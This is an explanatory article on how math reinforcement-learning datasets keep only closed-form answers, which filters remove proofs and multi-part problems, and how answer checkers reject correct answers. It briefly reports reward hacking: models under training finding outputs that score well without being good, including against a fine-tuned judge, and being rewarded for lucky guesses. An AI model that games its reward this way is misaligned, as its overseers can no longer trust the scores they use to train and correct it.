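# Selection bias from restricting math reinforcement-learning datasets to closed-form answers

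## How a mathematics problem becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. In mathematics, the program usually compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer, and rewards the model if they match. Research groups have released many open datasets for RLVR since early 2025, and most keep only problems with a closed-form answer, meaning one short expression such as a number or a formula. This excludes proofs and most tasks that ask for an example, an explanation or several results at once. Such tasks make up much of mathematics, so the datasets may misrepresent the subject. Models trained on them may develop uneven skills as a result, although it is also possible that the skewed data does them no harm.

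### The training loop

*BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 251,000 problems for this kind of training. In one sample problem, a bookseller makes a 12% profit on a book and would have made 18% by charging 18 dollars more. The task is to find what the book cost the bookseller, and the reference answer is 300 dollars.

During training, the model writes several solutions to this problem, with some randomness so that they differ. Each solution must put its final answer in a set place, usually a LaTeX box. A program extracts that answer and compares it with 300, giving a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that solutions scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Only the final answer affects the score, so a solution that reaches 300 through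 two mistakes that cancel out scores the same as one with correct working.

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which started from an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and scores each response. *Tulu 3* kept the objective and put a checking function where the reward model had been. Training maximises the average of

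v(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the problem, y is a solution sampled from the model π, and v is the checker's verdict. The KL term measures how far π has drifted from a reference copy of the model, π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting. Whatever a problem can teach has to pass through v, and a problem for which nobody can write a usable v stays out of the training set.

The scale of these runs is a major reason for the choice of v. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that made the method famous, reports a run with 32 questions per step, 16 solutions per question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded solutions across mathematics, programming, science and logic. Marking them by hand at five minutes each would take one person more than 200 working years. The run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a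 contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A neural network could judge answers quickly enough. DeepSeek refused to use one for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen such judges lead to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the judge to counter this would also have required more computing power and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek did use learned judges for general conversation when it trained the finished R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could bring back reward hacking. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, Verma (2026) likewise distinguishes preference tuning, which uses a learned judge, from RLVR, which uses a program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) adds that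 using a program avoids the subjectivity of human preference labels and the cost of collecting them.

One weakness of programs that compare answers is that they reward lucky guesses. Albalak and colleagues estimate that a model has a 25–50% chance of guessing the right option on a multiple-choice question, and each correct guess rewards whatever reasoning came before it. Their dataset therefore excludes multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions in their original form. The remaining requirements, that a problem have one correct answer and that the answer fit in a scalar or a formula, come from the need to compare answers.

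DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. Albalak and colleagues grant that proofs can be verified, but they set them aside for a later version of the dataset because a proof can take many correct forms and they saw no quick way to check one written in ordinary language. These objections concern the speed and reliability of grading, so better graders could weaken them.

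### One identity, four problems

Another sample problem in *BIG-MATH* concerns the series 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n+1)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Each term k/(k+1)! equals 1/k! − 1/(k+1)!. Rewriting every term this way makes neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only 1 − 1/(n+1)!. The same idea can appear as four quite different exercises.

| Kind of problem | Wording | What counts as correct |
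|---|---|---|
| Final-answer problem | What value does the sum approach as n grows? | 1 |
| Proof problem | Prove that the sum equals 1 − 1/(n+1)! for every positive whole number n. | Any valid argument |
| Construction problem | Write 1 as a sum of four different fractions, each with 1 on top. | Any of six sets of fractions |
| Open-ended problem | Which other series yield to this trick, and why? | No single result |

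Comparing answers works well for the limit problem. The reference answer is 1, and a wrong solution is not especially likely to produce it, although 1 is a common guess. Unlike the version in the table, the sample in *BIG-MATH* asks for the sum as well as the limit, but its reference answer contains only the limit. A model that gets the sum wrong but still answers 1 therefore receives the full reward.

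The proof version has no separate answer to check, because the question already states the result. Matching a response's text against a stored reference proof would reject correct work, since one proof may cancel terms while another uses induction, and the two may share hardly a line. Checking only the conclusion would accept any response that copied the question.

Rewording a proof problem as a yes-or-no question does not make its answer a reliable training reward. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns about one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. As worded in the paper, the problem is to decide whether some starting position makes the line use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The answer is yes, so a checker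 that looked for "yes" would reward a random guess half the time, even though only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants solved the problem.

Comparison with a stored answer also fails on the construction problem. Suppose the builder stores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/8 + 1/24 = 1, which comes from taking n = 3 in the identity. A model that answers 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/12 is also correct but scores 0, even though a program could easily check the answer by confirming that the fractions are distinct and add up to 1. With four fractions there are only six correct sets, so the builder could store them all, but the list grows quickly as the number of fractions increases.

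*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) uses R for the set of valid pairs (x, y) of a problem and a solution. A given x may have no valid y, one, or several. A full verifier tests whether (x, y) belongs to R, whereas answer comparison tests only whether y equals the stored solution y*. The two tests agree only when every valid solution is y* in some other notation. Programming tasks routinely use the full test, running the submitted code on test cases and accepting any program that behaves correctly. Mathematics datasets mostly use answer comparison, and even that takes some work, since a checker has to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number.

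Nobody has written down R for the question about other series. A marker would have to decide whether a proposed generalisation is correct, and then whether it is interesting or a trivial relabelling.

Dataset papers use "open-ended" in two conflicting senses, which can mislead readers. In *Big-Math*, an open-ended problem is one that a model cannot easily solve by guessing, which in practice means one without answer options. Albalak and colleagues therefore convert multiple-choice questions into "open-ended" problems that a program can grade, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*. Other papers use it for tasks that a program cannot readily grade. *SARL* (2026) applies it to non-verifiable tasks such as giving advice, and *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) applies it to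 tasks without standard answers, which it converts into multiple choice to make them gradable. Big-Math is meant to contain only problems that are open-ended in the first sense, and it excludes those that are open-ended in the second. Albalak and all ten co-authors also contributed to the paper by Xiang and colleagues, which uses the second sense in a section headed "Verifiable Versus Open-Ended Problems".

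### From GSM8K to the datasets of 2025

Final-answer collections are older than RLVR. GSM8K, with about 8,000 grade-school word problems, and MATH, with about 12,000 competition problems, both appeared in 2021. Albalak and colleagues report that most earlier work relied on them. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained on roughly 40,000 competition problems and still used a matching routine adopted from the MATH paper to compare boxed answers.

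After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, groups trying to reproduce it needed far more problems with answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists nine datasets that are wholly or partly mathematics, ranging from 1,000 to 773,000 problems. Most of the builders picked problems to suit the checker. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), for example, dropped proofs and long or complex answers, among other things, and ended with about 49,000 problems. ByteDance went further with DAPO-Math-17k, changing the questions so that every answer was an integer. The largest set in the list, Math-RLVR, is a partial exception because it has free-form reference answers and uses a language model to judge the match.

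The number of datasets makes the field look more varied than it is. Huang and colleagues traced 1.45 million entries from RLVR datasets back to where they first appeared, and 20 original sources accounted for over 99.7% of them. Most of the datasets were variants of a few shared ancestors, produced by filtering, rewriting and merging. If the builder of an early dataset removed a kind of problem, datasets derived from it will therefore tend to lack that kind too, unless someone returns to the original source. Reuse continues in later work. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained on DAPO's integer-answer problems combined with MATH, and separately on a subset of another 2025 collection.

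### Selection bias

What all this filtering produces is a sample of mathematics conditioned on checkability. Selection bias is the distortion that follows: the sample misrepresents mathematics wherever checkability goes together with something else about a problem, such as its topic, its level or the skill it exercises. Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion. For any trait t,

share of t in the dataset = share of t in the source × P(checkable | t) / P(checkable)

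so a trait gains ground when its problems are easier to check than average and loses ground when they are harder.

Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 problems, half algebra and half combinatorics, and a program can check 90% of the algebra and 30% of the combinatorics. The dataset keeps 450 algebra problems and 150 combinatorics problems, so combinatorics falls from half of the total to a quarter. If the program could check 60% of each, the dataset would again keep 600 problems, but half would still be combinatorics.

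Even if filtering kept 60% of the problems in every topic, the skills they require could be badly skewed. The surviving problems might all be "find the value" problems and the lost ones all "prove that" problems, and a chart of topics would not show this. Albalak and colleagues sort Big-Math by mathematical domain, using one scheme with 63 subject headings, and find a wide spread. This is good evidence that the topics vary, but it is very little evidence that the problems require different kinds of work.

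Selection bias is defined relative to a target population. Contest archives, textbooks and research papers differ even before filtering, so a dataset could represent olympiad problems fairly while being a poor sample of research. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that its model could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses in a trial run, and suggested "data selection bias" in pre-training and fine-tuning as a possible cause. This guess concerned the choice of training text in general, rather than answer format specifically.

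Three questions about filtering are often conflated: how many problems the filters drop, whether the remaining problems differ in kind from the source, and whether the trained model performs worse as a result. The first requires only counting, while the second requires classifying problems before and after filtering. The combinatorics example shows that these two are distinct, since losing 400 problems can leave the topic mix intact or severely distort it. Even a small loss can matter if it removes every problem of some type.

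It is even less certain that skewed data produces a worse model. Finding a hard final answer often takes the same argument that a proof would, so the practice may help with proofs too, but it may not, because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the argument. Settling this requires training runs that vary the kinds of problem and hold everything else fixed, since inspecting a dataset isn't enough.

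In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that many reported gains from RLVR combine real improvement with the effects of unequal numbers of attempts, a greater readiness to answer, and test problems that had leaked into training. When they re-ran published models under one standard protocol, two models' AIME 2024 scores differed from the published figures by 7.87 and 6.14 points. Differences in set-up between two papers could therefore easily hide a smaller effect of answer format.

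Huang and colleagues trained the same base models on several RLVR datasets and found that average scores differed much less between datasets at 1.7 billion parameters (a standard deviation of 0.59 points) than at 8 billion (2.17). A null result on a small model is therefore weak evidence that the choice of dataset doesn't matter. Their comparison also can't show how much is lost by leaving out proofs, because every run based its reward on the final answer.

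## Filters that drop problems by the form of the question

A form filter removes problems based on their type of question or answer, regardless of difficulty. Big-Math's form filters are unusually well documented because Albalak and colleagues published their search rules, their classifier prompts and how many problems each filter matched.

### Big-Math's filters, in order

Some selection happened before the filtering began. One of Big-Math's three sources is HARP, a set of US contest problems. Albalak and colleagues took only its "short answer" part, which should contain no proofs. The largest source, NuminaMath, includes problems from the contest mathematics forum Art of Problem Solving. NuminaMath's builders kept forum problems only if they contained plenty of LaTeX and at least one boxed expression or black square. A black square conventionally marks the end of a proof, so this rule could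 admit proofs without a boxed answer.

Big-Math's first form filter removes proofs that have no boxed answer. NuminaMath doesn't store answers separately from solutions, so Albalak and colleagues searched each solution for a boxed answer and dropped the problem unless they found exactly one. This also drops a two-part problem whose solution boxes each part's answer. The rule is easy to apply but crude, since it depends on how the writer typeset the solution. It drops a problem with one answer if the writer also boxed an intermediate result, and it keeps a proof if the writer boxed the last line.

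The remaining filters look for five kinds of question, and each filter has two versions. One uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The other asks Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, whether the question is of the unwanted kind. A match from either version is enough to remove the problem.

| Kind of question | What the regular expressions look for |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order, ignoring names such as "rectangle ABCD" |
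| True/false | "true" or "false" in the answer or the last line of the solution |
| Yes/no | The equivalent phrases in the answer or solution, or "is", "are", "do", "does" or "can" in the last line of the question |
| Multi-part | Roman numerals in order, or numbered parts such as (1) … (2), 1. … 2. or ① … ② |
| Proof | "prove that" or "a proof" in the question |

Read literally, the yes/no rule would remove the bookseller problem, which ends "What is the cost price of the book?" Big-Math includes that problem, so the actual expression must be narrower than its description. It may match only at the start of a sentence, which would still remove the windmill problem, whose question begins "Can we choose".

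The classifier's prompt for proofs covers more wordings than the two search phrases. It lists "Prove that", "Show that", "Demonstrate why", "Justify your answer" and "Explain why" as signs of a proof question, then gives five examples of proof questions and six of other questions. The prompt for multiple-choice questions is one sentence, with a description of labelled options and an instruction to answer yes or no.

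### Why the filters also delete usable problems

Albalak and colleagues developed these prompts by trial and error. In each round they ran the classifier, read 100 problems it had flagged and 100 it had passed, and added difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples. They stopped after five to eight rounds, when recall, the share of unwanted problems that a filter catches, exceeded 98%. The minimum for precision, the share of flagged problems that really are unwanted, was only 90%.

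Suppose a pool of 10,000 problems contains 1,000 proofs. A filter with 98% recall and 90% precision removes 980 proofs, along with about 109 problems that aren't proofs. Making the filter flag more problems catches some of the remaining 20 proofs but usually removes more problems that aren't proofs. Removing every problem that either of two filters flags has the same effect, because each filter adds its own false positives.

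Albalak and colleagues describe their filters as deliberately stricter than necessary. This is reasonable for someone building a dataset, because a proof left in can produce misleading rewards throughout training, whereas losing one problem matters little when there are more than 640,000 candidates. But the problems removed by mistake are those that look like the unwanted kind, such as questions that have a definite answer and also ask for a justification, rather than a random sample. The filters can therefore reduce the share of some types of problem that nobody meant to exclude.

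The 98% figure is also uncertain. In the example above, a filter with only 90% recall would leave 100 proofs among the 9,000 problems it passed, and a random sample of 100 passed problems would contain none of them about a third of the time. Reading 100 problems per round is a sensible way to decide when to stop revising a prompt, but it can't reliably distinguish 98% recall from 90% when unwanted problems are this rare.

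### Where the expressions and the classifier disagree

The classifier flags about 10,900 more problems as proofs than the expressions do. Together they flag roughly 40,500, and the expressions alone account for fewer than 100 of these. Many of the problems that only the classifier flags are probably real proofs with different wording, since a search for "prove that" misses any question that begins "Show that".

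Other dropped problems may have usable answers. One of the prompt's examples of a proof question asks whether a function f satisfies the inequality f(x) + f(1 − x) > 1, and adds: "If so, find the domain D; if not, provide an explanation." A reference answer could record this domain, although comparing two domains takes more work than comparing two numbers. The example steers the classifier towards treating such questions as proofs. Albalak and colleagues suggest investigating how many of the extra problems could return to the dataset.

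For multi-part questions, by contrast, the expressions flag more problems than the classifier. The difference is about 14,000 problems in Orca-Math (a synthetic set of grade-school problems), 6,500 in NuminaMath's olympiad set and 2,700 in MATH. The MATH figure is suspicious because the two versions together flag almost a quarter of the dataset as multi-part, although it stores only one final answer per problem. Numbering is a poor sign of separate questions. As described, a search for "(1)" followed by "(2)" would match any problem that mentions f(1) and then f(2).

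These differences imply that at least 23,000 of the roughly 88,000 problems in the multi-part category were flagged only by the expressions. If the classifier is right about at least half of them, the combined filter's precision is at most 87%, below the stated minimum of 90%. Nobody has published a hand check of the disputed problems, so the true precision could be higher or lower. The expressions also flag more multiple-choice questions than the classifier does in MATH and the olympiad set.

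### The reasons for each exclusion

Filters drop multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions because a model can guess the answer. Guessing is a problem only when the reward ignores the reasoning. A teacher who reads a student's working, for example, can ask a yes/no question without giving marks for a lucky guess.

Rewording can also remove the options. Albalak and colleagues used a larger Llama model to turn multiple-choice questions into questions with a direct answer, then had it judge the results. In one problem, x₁ and x₂ are different positive numbers, a is between 0 and 1, y₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 + a) and y₂ = (x₂ + ax₁)/(1 + a), and the question is how x₁x₂ compares with y₁y₂. The model rejected the reworded version because it still asked for one of the signs >, < or =, which the model judged to be effectively multiple choice.

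The judgement was right, but a better rewording would have kept the problem usable and preserved its mathematics. The question could have asked for y₁y₂ − x₁x₂, which equals a(x₁ − x₂)²/(1 + a)². This answer is hard to guess, and it settles the comparison because it is always positive.

The stated reason for dropping multi-part questions is that how to reward a model that gets only some parts right is still an open research question. This is the weakest of the reasons, since a builder can avoid partial credit by rewarding only solutions that get every part right. *AceReason-Nemotron* does this for programming, where code earns a reward only if it passes all the test cases, yet it excludes mathematics questions with several sub-questions. Under all-or-nothing grading, a model gets no signal from a question if it never gets every part right, but that is a matter of difficulty, which a solve-rate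 filter could handle problem by problem.

The case for excluding proofs is stronger, because a theorem can have many correct proofs and better software won't change that. But this variety doesn't make grading impossible. Albalak and colleagues mention translating proofs into a theorem-proving language, in which a program can check each step, but object that the translation can introduce errors. They also acknowledge that they assumed a very simple verifier, and that better ones would allow much broader coverage, including proofs and multi-part questions.

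### The same exclusions in other pipelines

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, gives a shorter version of the same rules. Mistral removed proofs and multi-part problems because they are difficult to verify. It reworded multiple-choice questions as statement-based problems to make them harder and the checking more robust. It also gives a program credit only if it passes all 20 tests for the problem.

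*AceReason-Nemotron* has the longest list of exclusions. Besides proofs and questions with several parts, it excludes multiple-choice and true/false questions, references to figures, text in other languages and very short prompts. It calls all of these "unsuitable data" without giving a separate reason for each. A missing figure can make a problem impossible to solve, which would be a defect under any grader. But a proof problem is complete as it stands, so listing the two together makes a limitation of the checker look like a fault in the problem.

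Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MIROMIND-M1*, explain more fully why they exclude proofs. Rule-based checkers may mark correct proofs and long free-form answers as wrong, and this mistaken negative feedback makes training unstable and can even cause it to collapse. The paper calls the removed proofs "non-verifiable", but its explanation concerns what rule-based methods can evaluate consistently. The team also limits the length of reference answers for similar reasons.

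Li and colleagues applied their filters to problems that other dataset builders had already filtered. Most of their million or so candidates came from NuminaMath-1.5, but they also included the integer-answer DAPO problems and about 50,000 problems from Big-Math.

| Pipeline | Multiple choice | True/false | Multi-part | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albalak and colleagues | Removes, then rewords some | Removes | Removes | Removes |
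| *Magistral* | Rewords | No stated rule | Removes | Removes |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Li and colleagues | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule | Removes |

All four builders remove proofs, but they disagree about multiple-choice questions, which some of them reword. The underlying criteria were still in use in 2026, when Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, built a mathematics dataset to train models that reason at length using less memory. They filtered it by guessability, verifiability and difficulty. The first two match Big-Math's reasons for excluding multiple-choice questions and proofs.

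### Three problems under Big-Math's rules

The classifier prompts include full problems as examples, so a reader can trace some of them through the rules. This assumes that each problem has a solution with exactly one boxed answer and so passes the first filter.

One problem asks which shapes the water surface can take when a sealed cube, exactly half full of water, is turned: "(1) triangle; (2) rectangle; (3) square; (4) regular hexagon". The surface always passes through the centre of the cube, and by symmetry no such section is a triangle, so the answer is 2, 3 and 4. The question has a single part, but its numbering matches the multi-part expression, and a match from either version removes the problem. The multiple-choice expression also matches. That is a fairer reason to remove it, although the four items allow 16 combinations, so a random guess succeeds only about 6% of the time.

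A second example reads "Prove", followed by the formula

1/(cos 0° cos 1°) + 1/(cos 1° cos 2°) + … + 1/(cos 88° cos 89°) = cos 1°/sin² 1°.

The problem contains neither "prove that" nor "a proof", so the expressions miss it, but the classifier should catch it because the prompt uses it as an example of a proof question. Yet its right-hand side is a closed-form answer. Multiplying each term by sin 1° turns it into a difference of two tangents, and neighbouring terms then cancel, much as in the factorial series. A dataset builder could delete the right-hand side and ask for the sum, which would arguably be harder because the solver would no longer know the target. However, Big-Math's rewording procedure handles only multiple-choice questions.

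In the "find and prove" problem, a snail called Turbo sits on a circle of circumference 1. Turbo receives an infinite list of distances and crawls each in turn, choosing clockwise or anticlockwise every time. The task is to determine the largest constant C such that, whenever all the distances are below C, Turbo can plan a route that leaves at least one point of the circle untouched. The prompt lists this as a non-proof question. It passes the form filters because it has one numerical answer, 1/2, and none of the expressions in the table should match the question.

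A full solution needs two arguments. If every distance is below 1/2, Turbo can pick a point to avoid and always set off along the longer of the two arcs leading to it. That arc is at least 1/2 long, so Turbo never reaches the point. No larger constant C = 1/2 + a works, because the distances could alternate between 1/2 and 1/2 + a/2. Two crawls in the same direction would then cover the whole circle. If Turbo instead reverses after every crawl, each pair of crawls shifts it by a/2 in the same direction, and it eventually passes over every point.

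If the question also said "and prove that no larger constant works", it would be removed from the dataset for containing "prove that", even though the answer and the mathematics would be the same. Without the added words, the question stays in the dataset, and a model gets the full reward even if it finds only the first argument and assumes the second, or guesses 1/2 because it is half the circle.

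## Answer checkers and the answers they cannot compare

Even when a problem passes the form filters, a correct solution can go unrewarded, because the same answer can be written in many ways and the answer checker may recognise only some of them. Most pipelines use a rule-based checker, which parses the solution's answer and the reference answer and compares them using fixed rules and symbolic algebra. Some use a model-based checker, a language model that determines whether the two answers are equivalent.

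### How a rule-based checker works

Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, is a typical example. Suppose the reference answer is 3m/2 − 1 and the model's solution ends with (3m − 2)/2 in a box. The checker first finds the box and extracts the text inside it.

Next it parses that LaTeX text into an expression that SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, can manipulate. It usually parses the reference answer the same way, which can introduce errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing the reference answer directly can alter it.

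The checker also normalises both answers by removing differences that don't affect their meaning, such as spacing commands, dollar signs and alternative commands for the same fraction. It does some of this before parsing, because a stray command can make the parser fail.

Finally, the checker compares the results. It accepts identical expressions at once. If both answers are numbers, it compares their values, so 0.5 matches 1/2. If they are formulas, SymPy subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Here the difference, 3m/2 − 1 − (3m − 2)/2, simplifies to zero, so the model gets its reward.

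The checker supplied with VERL, a popular library for this kind of training, does much less. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it mostly matches strings of characters. A string comparison would reject the answer above. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same pair of formulas as an example of a correct answer that rule-based checkers can mark wrong.

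### Equivalent answers that look different

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) present Principia, a collection of training problems and tests whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found that Math-Verify handled these "mathematical objects" badly. It rejected the following three answers.

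| Reference answer | Model's answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| f(u, v) = 1/(2π) · 1/(1 + v²) · e^(−u/2), u > 0, v real | f(u, v) = 1/(2π(v² + 1)) · e^(−u/2) for u > 0, v real | Order and grouping of the factors |
| −4ni, with an upright i | −4in, with an italic i | Order and typeface |
| "The generating function is" 2t²/(1 − t²) times the product of 1/(1 − tⁿ) over n ≥ 1 | 2t²/(1 − t²) times the product of 1/(1 − tᵐ) from m = 1 to infinity | Name of the index, extra words |

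The first failure more likely comes from the parser than from SymPy failing to match reordered terms, which is the paper's explanation. SymPy stores sums in a standard order and treats 1 + v² and v² + 1 as the same expression. The parser, however, has to handle a function name and conditions on u and v in both answers, as well as the word "for" in the middle of the model's answer. If the parser is the cause, a better algebra system wouldn't help much.

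In the third example, the index is only a placeholder. Written out, both products are 1/((1 − t)(1 − t²)(1 − t³)…), so changing n to m has no effect, but changing t to another letter would give a different function. A checker has to distinguish letters it can rename from those it can't. The extra words are in the reference answer, so a model can't avoid this mismatch by presenting its own answer more carefully.

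Sometimes the two answers alone don't contain enough information to show whether they match. In one example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the problem asks for an acute angle β, the reference answer is π/4, and the model gives 45°. Anyone who has read the question knows these are the same angle, but a checker that drops the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45. In another example, the reference answer is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, a textbook notation for the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model writes the equivalent n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A parser that doesn't support the notation could easily read the reference answer as the fourth power of a variable.

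Xu and colleagues sorted correct Big-Math answers that a checker had rejected into seven broad classes with 31 subdivisions. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, such as "Any odd number of participants" against "odd". Formatting differences came second. Notation differences came third, such as the interval (−∞, −5) against the inequality k < −5. Another class covers sets whose elements appear in a different order.

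Some of the examples count rounded answers as correct, such as 85.71 where the reference is 600/7 and 1.3% where it is 1.27%. A strict teacher might mark both wrong, so any count of missed answers depends partly on how much rounding the judge accepts.

### What Principia VerifyBench measures

To find out which kind of checker to trust, Aggarwal and colleagues built a test called Principia VerifyBench. They had the language models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B answer Principia problems, then checked the answers with both Math-Verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They sampled 200 pairs of answers on which the checkers disagreed, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 accepted only by o3.

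Eight people then labelled the pairs, with two people per pair, and the team kept the 168 pairs on which both agreed. Math-Verify matched the human label on 5.95% of these and o3 on 94.05%.

The 5.95% is Math-Verify's accuracy on pairs where it and o3 disagreed about whether the answers were equivalent. Exactly one checker was right on each pair, so the two percentages had to add up to 100. The test leaves out pairs on which the checkers agreed, which may be the great majority. If they disagree on 5% of all answers, o3's accuracy on the disputed ones implies that Math-Verify is wrong on about 4.7% of all answers, plus any on which both are wrong. If they disagree on 30%, the figure is about 28%.

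The test does show that when o3 and Math-Verify disagree about a mathematical object, o3 is nearly always right, whether Math-Verify accepted the pair or rejected it. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 of the pairs and wrongly accepted 88. The wrong acceptances are surprising, because the paper's three examples are all wrong rejections. But the sampling fixed the split between the two kinds of error at roughly half and half, so the counts don't show which is more common in practice.

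Other model-based checkers also did well on these pairs. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, matched the human labels on 92.26% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.24%. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, reached 82.74%. The sample may somewhat favour the GPT-OSS models, which generated the answers being judged. It also leaves out the 32 pairs on which the human labellers disagreed or were unsure, which were probably among the hardest.

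### How often checkers miss correct answers

An ordinary error rate has to be measured on a sample that doesn't depend on the checkers' verdicts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, generated answers with several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples. The table gives each rule-based checker's false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejected, for answers from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. WebInstruct-Verified, which the team tested separately, covers physics, finance and other subjects.

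| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Math-Verify rejects about 7% of correct answers on average across the four mathematics datasets. The paper's headline figure of 14% matches the average for VERL's string matcher, so it overstates the rate for checkers that parse LaTeX. At least 99% of the answers that each checker accepts on these datasets are correct.

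Even the lower rates probably understate how badly rule-based checkers would do on mathematics in general, because dataset builders mostly chose these problems for having answers that a program can compare. The higher miss rate on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers, gives some idea of how checkers do when answers are selected less carefully, although the subject matter also differs.

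Rule-based checkers also miss more correct answers as the models get better. Math-Verify recognised 92% of the correct answers from models that reason at length, and a higher share from weaker models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to complex problems that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If they are right, the checker fails most often on the problems that would be most useful for training a strong model.

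Xu and colleagues report a much larger number, but it is a share of only the answers that a checker had rejected. They generated four solutions to each Big-Math problem with a 7-billion-parameter model and took the boxed answers that Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these, about 87,000 out of 226,000, were correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake.

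Of the responses Prime Verifier rejected, 38.5% were correct, but the paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses. Four solutions to each of 251,000 problems make about a million, so Prime Verifier could have accepted up to 780,000. If nearly all the solutions had a boxed answer, the checker missed roughly 10% of the correct ones, which is consistent with the table. The 38.5% still matters for building datasets, because builders who discard problems as unsolved do so based on the rejected answers.

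### What the choice of checker does to training

A builder can combine the two kinds of checker by using a language model to check only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues did this with Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly simple answers, averaged 57.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with Math-Verify alone. Training took 25.7% longer. Model-based checkers are still vulnerable to reward hacking, which occurred with one that the team had fine-tuned.

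Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own small checker, TinyV, for the same role and found that it added about 6% overhead to training. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average score over four benchmarks rose from 51.82 to 54.46. Almost all of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, where the score rose from 58.64 to 68.68. The team had selected that benchmark's 250 problems because their answers are hard to compare. The average over the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.5 to 49.7.

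This is what we would expect if a better checker mainly helps with the kinds of answer that the rules get wrong. However, the experiment favoured TinyV, because all the training problems were ones where Prime Verifier had marked correct answers wrong. On the other hand, Prime Verifier graded the three benchmarks where scores barely changed, so it may have missed some of the improvement there.

To compare checkers, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base six times, once for each combination of three checkers and two training sets, DeepScaleR and Principia's training problems. The overall score is the average of eight test results: four for mathematical objects, two for multiple-choice questions and two for AIME contests.

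| Training data | Checker | Overall average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.31 | 12.50 |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 28.67 | 23.02 |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 29.93 | 25.00 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 24.17 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 16.30 | 5.52 |
| Principia | general-verifier | 9.54 | 0.42 |
| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.80 | 22.71 |

With DeepScaleR's simple answers, the choice of checker changes the overall average by less than two points. With mathematical-object answers, it changes the average by more than 22 points, and two of the three checkers give much worse results than any checker gave on DeepScaleR. Even on AIME, whose answers are easy to check, the model trained on Principia with Math-Verify scored less than half as high as it did before training.

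General-verifier's result is surprising, because its verdicts matched human judgements on VerifyBench far more often than Math-Verify's did. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that even a slightly imperfect checker can do serious harm. The kind of error may also matter, since rejecting a correct answer deprives the model of a reward, whereas accepting a wrong one trains it towards the mistake. On VerifyBench, general-verifier recognised 93% of the equivalent answer pairs, but 17% of the pairs it accepted weren't equivalent.

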